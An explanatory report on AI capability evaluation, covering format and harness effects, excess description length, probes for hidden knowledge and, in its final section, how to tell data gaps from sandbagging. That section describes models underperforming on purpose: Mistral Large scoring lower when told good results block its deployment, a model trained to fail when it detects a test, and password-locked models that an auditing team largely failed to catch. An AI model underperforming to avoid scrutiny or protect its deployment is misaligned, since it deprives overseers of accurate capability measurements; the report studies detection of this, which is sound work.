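A model may perform well in one format and poorly in another, and this gap can close or persist for reasons an evaluator can't see from outside. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a special prompt that got the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to play legal chess. Its author remembered GPT-4 needing the same prompt a few months earlier, but found on trying again that GPT-4 could play legally for a long time without it. The gap may remain even after fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, the same GPT-3.5 chat model played much better after fine-tuning if it saw the game so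 far as one block of notation rather than as alternating chat messages. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to check a low score still has to choose a format, and may choose a poor one.

How well current models play chess depends on who tests them and how. In April 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led a chess leaderboard named "Continuation" with a rating of 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led a companion leaderboard named "Reasoning" with 1869. Both ratings are close to Slatton's estimate for the completion model of 2023, although ratings from different sets of opponents are only roughly comparable. *ChessArena (2026)* found weaker play. It tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some even lost to a player making random moves. But a small model that the researchers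 fine-tuned on chess came close to much larger reasoning models, so some of those low scores may reflect training more than what models of that size can learn.

*ChessBench (2026)*, a July report that names only the chatbot Claude.ai as its author, claims that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This claim needs more caution than the earlier results, but if it holds up, it shows that Claude Opus could often pick a legal move from a list but seldom find one unaided. It doesn't show a latent ability to follow the rules, because the list supplies the legal moves, as a dictionary in the prompt would supply a translation.

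The human language a test is written in can produce the same kind of gap, as in the earlier example of the student who fails an arithmetic test because he cannot read it. As with chess, the simplest check is to present the same items in more than one form and see whether the score changes.

### Too few items at the right difficulty

A test also needs items near the limit of the model's ability. METR's method makes the reason easy to see. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time $t$ that a human expert needs for the task, of the form

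$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the model's chance of success is one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. To estimate $h$ precisely, METR needs both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails. If a model solves nearly every task, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 hours may fit the results about equally well.

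The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, introduced a larger set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The enlarged set had run short of hard enough tasks in a little over three months. The strongest models of 2026 may be able to do work that takes an expert several days, but this test can't measure how much of that work they can do.

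Adding a few long tasks would not fix this. If a test had only five tasks in its longest range, and a model had an even chance of solving each, it would solve four or five of them 19% of the time, and none or one just as often. An evaluator could easily conclude from the first result that the model has mastered tasks of that length, or from the second that it can't do them.

Long tasks are also expensive to make. METR usually times each task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, and one attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

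A test can also miss a capability if it has too few easy tasks. If the only measure were games won against Maia-1100, a model that loses narrowly would score zero, the same as one that barely knows the rules. *ChessArena* partly avoids this by also testing basic understanding, choice of moves and puzzles.

### When the harness is responsible

Sometimes the test items are sound, but the software around the model, called the harness, lowers its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out each game's rules and goal, and play efficiently. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores.

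The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, it keeps only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (a step called compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
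|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

OpenAI had found the same kind of effect two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games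 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells access to these features, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed a similar effect.

This is a harness effect rather than a gap in the test data, since both harnesses used the same kind of games and more games would not have helped. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, though. OpenAI says its models are trained with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions unlike their training, as the chat format did with chess. In practice, an evaluator fixes a data gap by adding or rewording items, and a harness effect by changing the model's memory or tools while keeping the items the same.

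The lower score is also valid. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it thinks a truly general system should cope under those conditions. The adapter shows what the model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed the comparison without mentioning this.

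### Looking for what a test leaves out

The obvious way to find gaps is to list the skills that matter and count the test items for each. The list should separate formats and levels of difficulty as well as subjects. Ten types of task in four formats at five levels make 200 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items would average only five per combination, and many combinations would probably have none. Counting items takes little effort and would immediately reveal a shortage of long tasks. But the evaluators have to think of the right categories. Before the completion model came out, an evaluator would probably have listed "plays chess" as one skill, without separating talking about a game from continuing a game record.

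Researchers have also tried having models invent the missing tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) made one model the "scientist" and another the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new family of tasks, written as code with instructions and a scoring method. It adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance and discards proposals too similar to existing tasks. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the results go into an archive used in the next round.

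With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which the researchers sorted into 25 groups, from word puzzles to legal interpretation. Some tasks revealed unexpected strengths, such as solving a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online. GPT-4o also failed at tasks that look trivial, such as doing three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but did not replace "dog".

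Each task cost about ten cents. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scoring mostly agreed with human judgement. However, the scoring was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks, which is a problem for anyone trying to find the upper end of a model's abilities.

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) give a "profiler" model the questions from an existing test, the target model's answers and reasoning, and a note of which answers were wrong. The profiler proposes a pattern in the errors and writes new questions to test it. The method keeps the questions that the target gets wrong, checks them for variety and groups them to produce descriptions of what goes wrong.

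This approach found hundreds of weak spots in subjects such as law, forecasting and politeness in four languages. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini tended to accept false claims when the prompt repeated them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 misjudged sarcasm in polite wording. A run that yields about 50 questions needs roughly a million input tokens (words and pieces of words), and the resulting question sets are smaller and noisier than ordinary tests.

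Because the method keeps only failures, it can't directly find a skill that the original test missed, but it can offer clues. Brown and colleagues rank the weak spots by how little the models' results on them follow the models' order on the original test. This often brings up tasks that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. The chess results had the same odd pattern, and a stronger model that fails where a weaker one succeeds is worth examining more closely.

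Both methods depend on which tasks or questions the generating model proposes. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. These included most of the areas GPT-4o had covered, along with more unusual ones it had missed, such as languages for imaginary species. GPT-4o's own search was also incomplete, since about a fifth of its proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. Brown and colleagues found that the generator's strength matters too. When they looked for forecasts that contradict one another, questions written by DeepSeek-R1 had nearly twice the inconsistency scores of those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

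Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models together. That widens the search, but models trained on much the same text may miss the same capabilities. The experiments also used only written tasks with a single reply, and always gave the subject model the same basic prompt to reason in steps. They would have missed a skill that needs a long project, a tool or an unusual format, even if the scientist model had asked for it.

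## How can a hidden capability be told from a missing one?

Failing a task doesn't show whether a model's ability is hidden or missing. Two models can both score zero on a set of multiplication problems, although one needs only a few worked examples to solve most of them and the other needs thousands. Their scores may match again after training, but the second model had to learn much more from its examples. If three worked examples raise a model's score from zero to 90%, the model must have had most of the skill already, because three examples can't contain everything a learner needs to know about multiplication.

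### Counting the bits that examples supply

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a number. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the loss, which is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. For a question $x$ with the right answer $y$, a model with parameters $\theta$ has the loss

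$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A model that assigns the right answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. At one quarter the loss is 2 bits, and at certainty it is zero. In information theory, the loss is also the number of bits someone needs to send the answer to a person who has the same model, because better predictions allow a shorter code.

Donoway and colleagues explain the rest through a sender and a receiver, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice has $n$ questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model as hers. She could send him billions of parameters, but she can send the answers instead. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, Bob decodes it with his copy, and both then train on it. Their models stay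 identical, so she can encode the second answer with the updated model, and so on. As the model improves, the answers get cheaper to send. The whole transmission costs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

bits, where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters after the first $i-1$ examples. Each answer enters the sum before the model trains on it, so memorizing that answer can't lower its cost. Alice and Bob can then train on the same examples as many more times as they like, and she has nothing further to send.

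Not everything Alice sent improved the model. Even the final model, with parameters $\theta^*$, has some average loss $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ on new questions of the same kind. Sending $n$ new answers with that model would cost $n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits, and EDL subtracts this amount:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

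The result estimates how much information the model absorbed from the examples and can use on new questions. A researcher can calculate it from ordinary training records and a held-out test set.

Two invented cases show the arithmetic. Suppose two models face questions with four possible answers, and both begin by guessing, at a loss of 2 bits. The first model trains on four examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and has a final test loss of 0.2. Its EDL is

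$$(2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) - 4 \times 0.2 = 2.2 \text{ bits}.$$

The second model needs a hundred examples, with an average loss of 1.5 bits, to reach the same test loss. Its EDL is

$$100 \times 1.5 - 100 \times 0.2 = 130 \text{ bits}.$$

Both models now give the right answer a probability of about 87%. Accuracy scores taken before or after training would not distinguish them, but the second model absorbed about 60 times as much information as the first.

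A low EDL is evidence of a latent capability only if the model also improved a lot. A third model that guessed throughout would need 2 bits to encode every answer and still have a test loss of 2 bits, so its EDL would be zero even though it had not improved.

### How eliciting and teaching differ

Donoway and colleagues call the two processes elicitation and teaching, and they expect each to leave recognizable signs as the training set grows. One sign is the EDL per example, which the researcher finds by repeating the training with sets of different sizes. The table continues the two invented cases under three assumptions. The first model's test loss after each example equals its loss on the next example. The second model's loss averages 2.0 bits over the first ten examples, after which its test loss has fallen only to 1.95 bits. Neither model improves after its test loss reaches 0.2 bits.

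| Training examples | First model: EDL per example | Second model: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.22 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 0.022 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0022 bits | 0.13 bits |

In the first column of results, where the model already has the skill, the figure falls from the start because the earliest examples bring the skill out and later ones add nothing. In the second column, where the model lacks the skill, the figure rises at first because such a model often can't apply any of the skill to new questions until it has seen most of its parts. The figure falls only once the model has learned the task.

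Another sign is how much information each trainable parameter absorbs when only a few parameters can change. To save computing power, people often fine-tune a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leave the original model alone; LoRA is the best-known method. An adapter can absorb a limited amount of information before it falls behind full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter when training elicits a skill, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it teaches one.

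Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in a separate study that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is in the same range, which suggests that an adapter falls behind at that point because it is nearly full. Storage limits can't explain the much lower threshold for elicitation. Perhaps the model has little left to learn in that case, but Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations and the theory behind them as an open question.

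### Output formats and shuffled answers

A model can also show the signs of elicitation when it has learned only how to format its answers. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model can't multiply and has to write its results as "The answer is" followed by a number. The phrase takes 5 bits to encode in the first example, 1 bit in the second and none afterwards, while the result takes the same number of bits every time because the model is guessing. The EDL is then 6 bits however many examples follow, so the EDL per example falls from 2 bits with three examples to 0.06 bits with a hundred. The total EDL is small and the loss has dropped, but the model multiplies no better than before.

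If the model later begins to learn multiplication, the EDL per example should rise again, but a researcher who stopped at a hundred examples might never see this. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. Researchers can also teach the format beforehand, for instance with instructions or examples in the prompt.

Sometimes, though, the format is the main obstacle, as it was for GPT-4o at chess. Evaluators need to check whether the answers themselves improve.

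A second check is to shuffle the answers among the questions, which destroys any connection between them. With four equally common answers, encoding each answer during training then takes 2 bits and the test loss is still 2 bits, so the EDL should be about zero. The model may memorize the shuffled answers perfectly, but this doesn't help it with new questions. Overtraining can push the EDL below zero by making the model's predictions worse than they were at the start.

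Shuffling doesn't change the format or how often each answer occurs. If the EDL is still clearly positive after shuffling, the model has probably learned one of these, so the shuffled run also gives a rough estimate of how much of the original EDL came from them.

### What happened when researchers supplied the missing knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper that tests the measure, covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the smaller-scale TinyStories-1B. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. EDL per example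 fell steadily when the capability was already present, but rose at first when it had to be taught. Shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero.

These comparisons alone don't prove that prior knowledge makes the difference, because the tasks that needed few bits may have been easier to learn. The researchers therefore changed the prior knowledge directly. In one experiment, they took a task that the model had to learn from scratch, first taught the model a related skill (multiplication in operator notation), and then measured how much information it needed for the task. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary of the results, the thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

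This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the target task stayed the same and only the model's preparation changed. It is also a controlled version of the earlier chemistry example, in which only the notation was unfamiliar. Once the model had learned multiplication in one form, it needed little further information to use it in the target task.

The experiment doesn't establish a universal threshold, in bits, between latent and absent skills. Its largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers knew what they had taught it. With a commercial model whose training data are secret, an evaluator has to use the result to infer what the model was taught. But the experiment suggests that an evaluator who suspects a latent skill could use a similar model known to lack it as a control, giving both models the same training and comparing their EDL figures.

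### Training only a few parameters

Instead of counting the information in the examples, researchers can restrict how much of the model may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) does this by choosing some parameters at random, training only those and leaving the rest fixed. If $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_k$ the score after training $k$ parameters, and $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning, the share of the gap that the restricted training closes is

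$$\frac{s_k - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}.$$

Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. As more parameters were trained, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. This pattern held across task formats, subjects, and model sizes and families, including reasoning models, and also when the models used more computing power to answer.

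A hundred parameters would store 200 bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits each, or about 25 characters of plain text. That is enough for a short instruction but hardly for a new skill, so most of what the trained model used must already have been in the other parameters. The estimate is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from models that were learning facts, but even several times 200 bits would be tiny.

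However, "up to 50%" is the best result, so other tasks recovered less from so few parameters. The ceiling for these percentages is full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning mainly improved the format of the answers, closing 95% of the gap would mean only that a few thousand parameters can fix the format. The abstract describes the method as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. That description is fair, because the distinction also requires knowing how many parameters a model needs when it lacks the capability.

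*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) offers a partial comparison by restricting training to a few randomly chosen directions, each of which changes many parameters together. A tiny pre-trained language model learned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative when training could use 0.43% to 0.62% of the available directions, or roughly 1,800 to 2,600. Small untrained networks needed 14% to 32%, a share 35 to 75 times as large. One would expect this difference if pre-training had already supplied most of the skill. But the untrained networks had different designs, and the researchers tried only one language model on one task. They warn against extending the result to large language models without further experiments.

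When fine-tuning succeeds with few trained parameters, this may reflect a small dataset as well as a latent skill. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that training a random subset of parameters came close to full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning did comparatively better with larger datasets. The paper's explanation is that larger datasets take more parameters to fit.

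*Neural Thickets* (2026) made many random changes to a pre-trained model's parameters, then kept the versions that scored best and combined them, without any gradual training. Versions that were good at particular tasks were common among the changed versions of large, well-trained models, but for small or poorly trained models they were so rare that finding them required ordinary training. Random changes contain no information about a task, so any such information comes from choosing among them. Picking the best of 1,000 versions supplies at most about 10 bits ($\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$). If that choice greatly improves a model, the model must already have been close to having the skill.

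### Facts that a model recognizes but never states

Fine-tuning is a weaker test for isolated facts than for skills, because a worked multiplication can help a model with other multiplications, but learning one person's employer doesn't help it name another's. If training on questions about half of the people in a dataset doesn't help the model answer questions about the other half, as happened with the invented biographies, the model may lack the facts or may store them somewhere that question-and-answer training doesn't reach. Looking inside the model can provide further evidence.

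Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain more facts than they express. They define knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, collect every pair that consists of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. If $S$ is some way of scoring answers with the model, the model's knowledge under that method is

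$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\,[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\,],$$

which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. At $K = 1$, every correct answer beats every wrong one. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a higher $K$ than any score based on its visible output.

Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a recording's label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and had another language model mark them. If the answer listed in the dataset was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

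The study tried three external scores. Two were based on the probability that the model would produce an answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether a given answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, which read the model's activity after the model had received a question and a candidate answer.

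The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best external score for all three models and all four types of fact. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Of the external scores, the "True" question always did best. So an evaluator without access to a model's internals can detect part of what the model fails to say in answer to a direct question by asking it to check a proposed answer.

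In one example, Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to check answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. But the probe ranked "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above all four wrong candidates.

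For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. If an answer had a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample, 1,000 independent samples would miss it only about 5% of the time. An evaluator using repeated sampling would therefore need far more attempts to find most of these answers and might never find some.

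A probe may itself learn the answer, in which case its results would reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model contains. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions that contained no knowledge from the test questions. They used a linear probe, which limits what it can calculate. They also trained it mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn what the model's activity looks like when the model contains the fact.

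In training, the correct examples were the model's most likely answers, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. The probe might therefore have learned only to score likely answers higher. That shortcut would have lowered the scores of correct answers the model never produced, so it can't explain the 9%.

Luck may explain part of this result. If a question had only four wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five. This can't have happened often where the samples contained many different names, and luck wouldn't explain why the probe did better on average across all 12 combinations of model and fact type. The strict measure is also sensitive to marking errors, since one mislabelled answer can change a perfect score to zero or the reverse. The 40% average difference is more reliable than the 9% figure because it uses all the pairs and depends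 less on any one of them.

The probe reads the model after the candidate answer has appeared, so it may be detecting recognition rather than recall. As with the reversed facts, a model shown "Volvo Buses" might connect it with the B58 bus, even though it can't get from the B58 to "Volvo Buses". The fact would then be available only to someone who already had the right candidate. It is easy to list vehicle manufacturers, but as Gekhman and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible spouse among the world's 8.2 billion people.

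The models' ordinary answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a user would have to know the answer already to do this. By the budget-based definition, the increase to 23.7% reflects latent capability. The further increase to 32.0% isn't achievable until someone finds a way to produce better candidates.

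### Limits of the information test

The difference between eliciting and teaching is one of degree. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) argues that a model with broad pre-training probably has at least some capability relevant to a new task. The paper calls a capability strongly relevant if it is enough to solve the whole task, and weakly relevant otherwise. Most fine-tuning probably brings out some of the capabilities a task needs and teaches others. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making reachable behaviour more likely from extending what a model can reach, and applies this distinction to both fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. But which behaviour counts as reachable depends on how many attempts the model is given.

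EDL doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose that a model's loss falls in a straight line from $L_0$ to zero over $N$ examples. With a training set of $n$ examples, the EDL per example is then approximately

$$\frac{L_0\, n}{2N} \;\text{ for } n \leq N, \qquad \frac{L_0\, N}{2n} \;\text{ for } n > N.$$

The curve rises until the model has seen $N$ examples and then falls. A skill that emerges after three examples and one that takes 3,000 produce curves of the same shape, with peaks in different places. A researcher whose smallest training set has ten examples will see only the falling part of the first curve and will call it elicitation. Real learning is less regular, but whether the researcher sees a rise or a fall still depends on which training set sizes they try. Reporting the number of bits and the improvement they brought is more informative than reporting only "latent" or "absent".

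The result also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues compare two training runs with the same starting model, data and final test loss, but one takes steps a tenth as large. The slower run has a higher loss on the early answers, so its EDL is higher. They treat this as a real difference in how efficiently the methods learn and advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models.

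For an evaluator, this makes a low EDL more convincing than a high one. If a few bits bring a large and genuine improvement, a few bits were enough, even if other methods would have needed more. A high EDL may only mean that the training was inefficient, and a better method could still show that the skill was latent. But low values are noisy, because when a model learns from a handful of examples, the EDL depends heavily on which examples come first. A single run is therefore weak evidence, and Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the variation across datasets or orderings.

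A low EDL can also come from a shortcut. If the longest option in a set of multiple-choice questions is usually correct, a model can learn this from a few examples and do well on test questions from the same source. EDL reflects better predictions, but not how the model makes them. The evaluator would have to test the model on questions without that pattern before attributing the improvement to a latent skill.

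EDL's most serious practical limit is that it needs labelled examples of the right kind for both training and testing, and in a data gap those may be what is missing. Enough of the test examples must also use the skill, because a rule that applies to 1% of them can improve the average loss by only 1% of its average gain on those examples. In the invented programming case, the evaluators had only Python problems. Even if they had measured EDL carefully, they would probably have found that the model needed a lot of information to get better at Python, and they would still have known nothing about the other languages, which it was already good at.

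## How can a data gap be told from deliberate underperformance?

Training on a few examples can reveal that a model already had a skill, but not why the model had failed to use it. Its original training data may have lacked the right examples, or it may have been sandbagging. The model has the skill in both cases, so a measure such as excess description length would probably be low in both. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change something that should affect the score in only one case.

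### What each explanation predicts

If the model in the earlier example does badly on chemistry questions in an unusual notation because it has seen too few examples, its scores should get worse as the notation gets rarer in the training data, and other models trained on similar data should have the same trouble. Warning the model that a high score will have bad consequences should make no difference, because a warning doesn't teach it the notation. If the model is sandbagging, its score should depend on what it or its developer stands to gain.

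| What the evaluator changes | If the right examples are missing | If the model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, from common to rare | Scores fall as tasks get rarer | Scores fall where a low score is useful |
| The model, to a sibling with similar training data | The sibling has the same weakness | The sibling may do well |
| The consequences of a high score | Little change | Scores change |
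| Signs that this is a test | Little change | Scores fall when the signs are present |

McCoy and colleagues' results with ciphers support the link between rare tasks and low scores. But rarity is a poor way to tell a data gap from sandbagging in the subjects where sandbagging would matter most. A low score on a weapons test could mean that the developer removed text about weapons from the training data, or that the developer or the model is hiding what the model knows. A sandbagging model that imitates a weaker one would probably also copy its trouble with rare tasks. None of the sandbagging experiments below compared scores with the rarity of the tasks, so using rarity to catch sandbagging remains untested.

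A sibling is most useful if the evaluator knows it is honest. Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform, then tried various prompts on them. The resulting improvements distinguished these models only when compared with the original versions. Auditors may have access to an earlier version of a model, but it is unlikely to be both equally capable and known to be honest. Siblings may also have learned to underperform deliberately from the same training, in which case their shared weakness would look like a data gap.

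Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stakes more directly in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They asked Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems. Before each problem, the model read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. In the control condition, the note said it would not be deployed if it did badly. Mistral Large underperformed with the first note, although nobody had told it to. As in the earlier experiment with a limit on correct answers, a data gap can't explain the difference. The model may have been protecting its own deployment, or it may have read the note as a hint about what the developer wanted.

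The reversed note is an important control, because benign models also react to changes in a prompt. Taylor and colleagues tried 16 system prompts (general instructions placed before a task), which included promises of rewards, threats and a psalm. Many of them improved benign models as much as sandbagging ones, or more. An evaluator also needs enough questions. If two scores are near 50% and each comes from $n$ separate questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

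$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is about 7 percentage points for 100 questions and 3.5 for 400. A 10-point drop on 100 questions could easily be luck, though asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the error.

Signs of testing can have a much larger effect. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever its prompt indicated an evaluation. They varied the wording of this cue in training and used new wording in the test. The model answered 85% of multiple-choice science questions correctly without the cue and 4% with it. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must have recognized most of the right answers to avoid them so consistently. However, a model that underperformed more carefully would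 stay above the level of guessing, so this sign would be missing, and researchers had trained this model to underperform.

Some data gaps, like some sandbagging, appear only when a model recognizes a test. In a hypothetical case from van der Weij and colleagues, stray transcripts in the training data teach a model to copy weaker models' mistakes. Disguising the test would raise this model's score, as it might a sandbagger's. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by changing the stakes but not the questions, though this won't reveal a model that underperforms whatever the stakes. A developer who wants to deceive auditors could train such a model.

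### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, the AI safety research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detection methods in conditions closer to a real audit. In a game that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team did not know how the red team had made the models. It could not use comparisons between the five as evidence, because the game was meant to resemble an audit of a single model, but it could compare each one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small reference model that it knew to be benign.

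The red team chose five tests: BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), Intercode CTF (hacking puzzles that require software tools) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. It password-locked two of the models, Cedar and Oak, so that they imitated a weaker model by default. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on the hacking puzzles.

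The other three models were benign but had features that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, habits that the red team also gave to Oak. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked about nine times its real size.

To win, the blue team had to put the overall probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. It spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, when it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations.

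| Model | What it really was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Probability of sandbagging, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Broad sandbagger | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Selective sandbagger | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. It would have got three right by calling them all benign. Its errors were serious. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it gave a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning problems, where it was not, and 75% on the hacking puzzles, where it was. These probabilities probably exaggerate how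 sure the team was, since the winning rules rewarded extreme answers.

An evaluator can easily mistake a missing capability for a withheld one. The blue team expected a model as large as Yew to do better than the reference model and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, but Yew was doing as well as it could. A close comparison would have found its answers nearly identical to the reference model's. That wouldn't have settled whether Yew was sandbagging, because a sandbagger might imitate the reference model, as Cedar did.

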